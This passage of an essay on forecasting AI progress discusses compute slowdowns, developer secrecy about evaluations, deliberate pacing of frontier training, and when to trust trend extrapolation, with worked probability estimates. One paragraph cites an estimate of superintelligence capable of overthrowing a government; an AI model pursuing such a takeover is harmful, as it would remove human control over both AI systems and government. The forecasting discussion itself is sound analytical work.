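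A compute slowdown would affect nearly every entry in the table at once, because pretraining, RL and experiments all need chips. If ECI progress were proportional to compute growth, halving that growth would slow progress from 14 points a year to 7. A forecaster should therefore treat the slowdown as a separate scenario with lower growth rates throughout, instead of adding it as another competing driver.

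There is no sign of such a slowdown yet. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites Epoch AI data showing that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 is for OpenAI and Anthropic. If construction slowed, the two companies could keep growing for a while by taking a larger share, but that share can at most triple because it is already about a third.

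### Secrecy

Outsiders may also learn about a new driver late. METR judged that Anthropic's models of 15 July 2026 had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, but this judgement became public only on 5 November, 113 days after the July date. At 28 ECI points a year, the frontier would advance almost 9 points in that time.

A lack of public signs is weak evidence that no new driver exists, because developers have reason to withhold the evidence that would reveal one. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to avoid helping other developers, a reason that applies most strongly to evidence of a powerful new method. According to a METR summary that Mowshowitz quotes, the data METR saw included measures of pretraining and RL, the compute used in each, and forecasts of a future model's results. Forecasters should therefore lower the probability of "something else" only slowly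 when no public signs appear.

Secrecy makes even basic inputs hard to check. Greenblatt guessed in April that Mythos had used around 10^27 operations, but this guess can't be checked against Kaplan's December disclosure, which included no figure for Mythos.

### Deliberate pacing

A developer may also slow down on purpose. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* that Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next frontier model by six weeks, to January 2027. Anthropic also proposed that Congress consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help improve later ones. OpenAI posted its own limits the same day but did not specify a role for government.

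The six-week delay alone would be hard to detect in the data. At 14 ECI points a year, it would reduce progress by 1.6 points, well within the margin of error for a single model. The proposed wait could matter much more if it applied to every generation. If a generation normally takes six months and the wait adds three, progress slows by a third, from 14 points a year to 9.3. The slowdown could be smaller if people continued the research without the newest model, and larger if AI assistance had been speeding up each generation.

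Pacing can also make a driver look exhausted when a company has decided not to use it. If OpenAI's pretraining loss levels off in 2027, a forecaster would need to check whether the company had agreed to a limit before concluding that pretraining had stopped working.

Forecasters can avoid some of this confusion by making separate estimates for a world with a slowdown and a world without one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year if nobody slows down. If a forecaster accepted that estimate, gave a 40% chance of a serious slowdown and thought the chance of such superintelligence would then be 10%, the overall estimate would be 0.6 × 33% + 0.4 × 10%, or 24%. Strong evidence of acceleration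 could raise the one-in-three estimate. It could also raise the 40%, because governments and companies would have more reason to slow down.

### Why not just extend the trend?

The simplest alternative is to extend the overall trend and ignore drivers. A good argument for this is that reasoning about drivers tends to produce forecasts of a slowdown, because people can easily see an existing method running into limits, while its replacement may still be a small experiment or a secret. Sceptics were right that pretraining had stalled in late 2024 and had good reason to expect growth in RL compute to slow in 2025, but overall progress continued both times.

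Companies also move chips and staff towards whatever works best, which makes total progress steadier than progress from any single source. OpenAI's progress seems to have shifted towards pretraining in 2026 without a visible break in the ECI trend. In early 2025, Todd would have made a better forecast by trusting the faster trend than by assuming progress would slow halfway to the old one.

However, extending a trend fails when a new driver changes its slope. A forecast that extended the pre-reasoning trend from September 2024 would now be about 23 ECI points too low. Almost 5 of those points come from the initial jump, and 18 come from the old trend's slower growth over more than two years. The pair of lines that performed best in Epoch AI's tests avoids this error only because it separates reasoning models from the rest, and nobody could have drawn the second line before those models existed.

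Drivers matter more the further ahead a forecast looks. At the rough historical rate of one change every six and a half years, the chance of a new main driver is about 7% over six months, 26% over two years and 54% over five. Extending the current trend is therefore hard to beat for a six-month forecast, but a five-year forecast that does so has a roughly even chance of missing a new driver that could change the slope.
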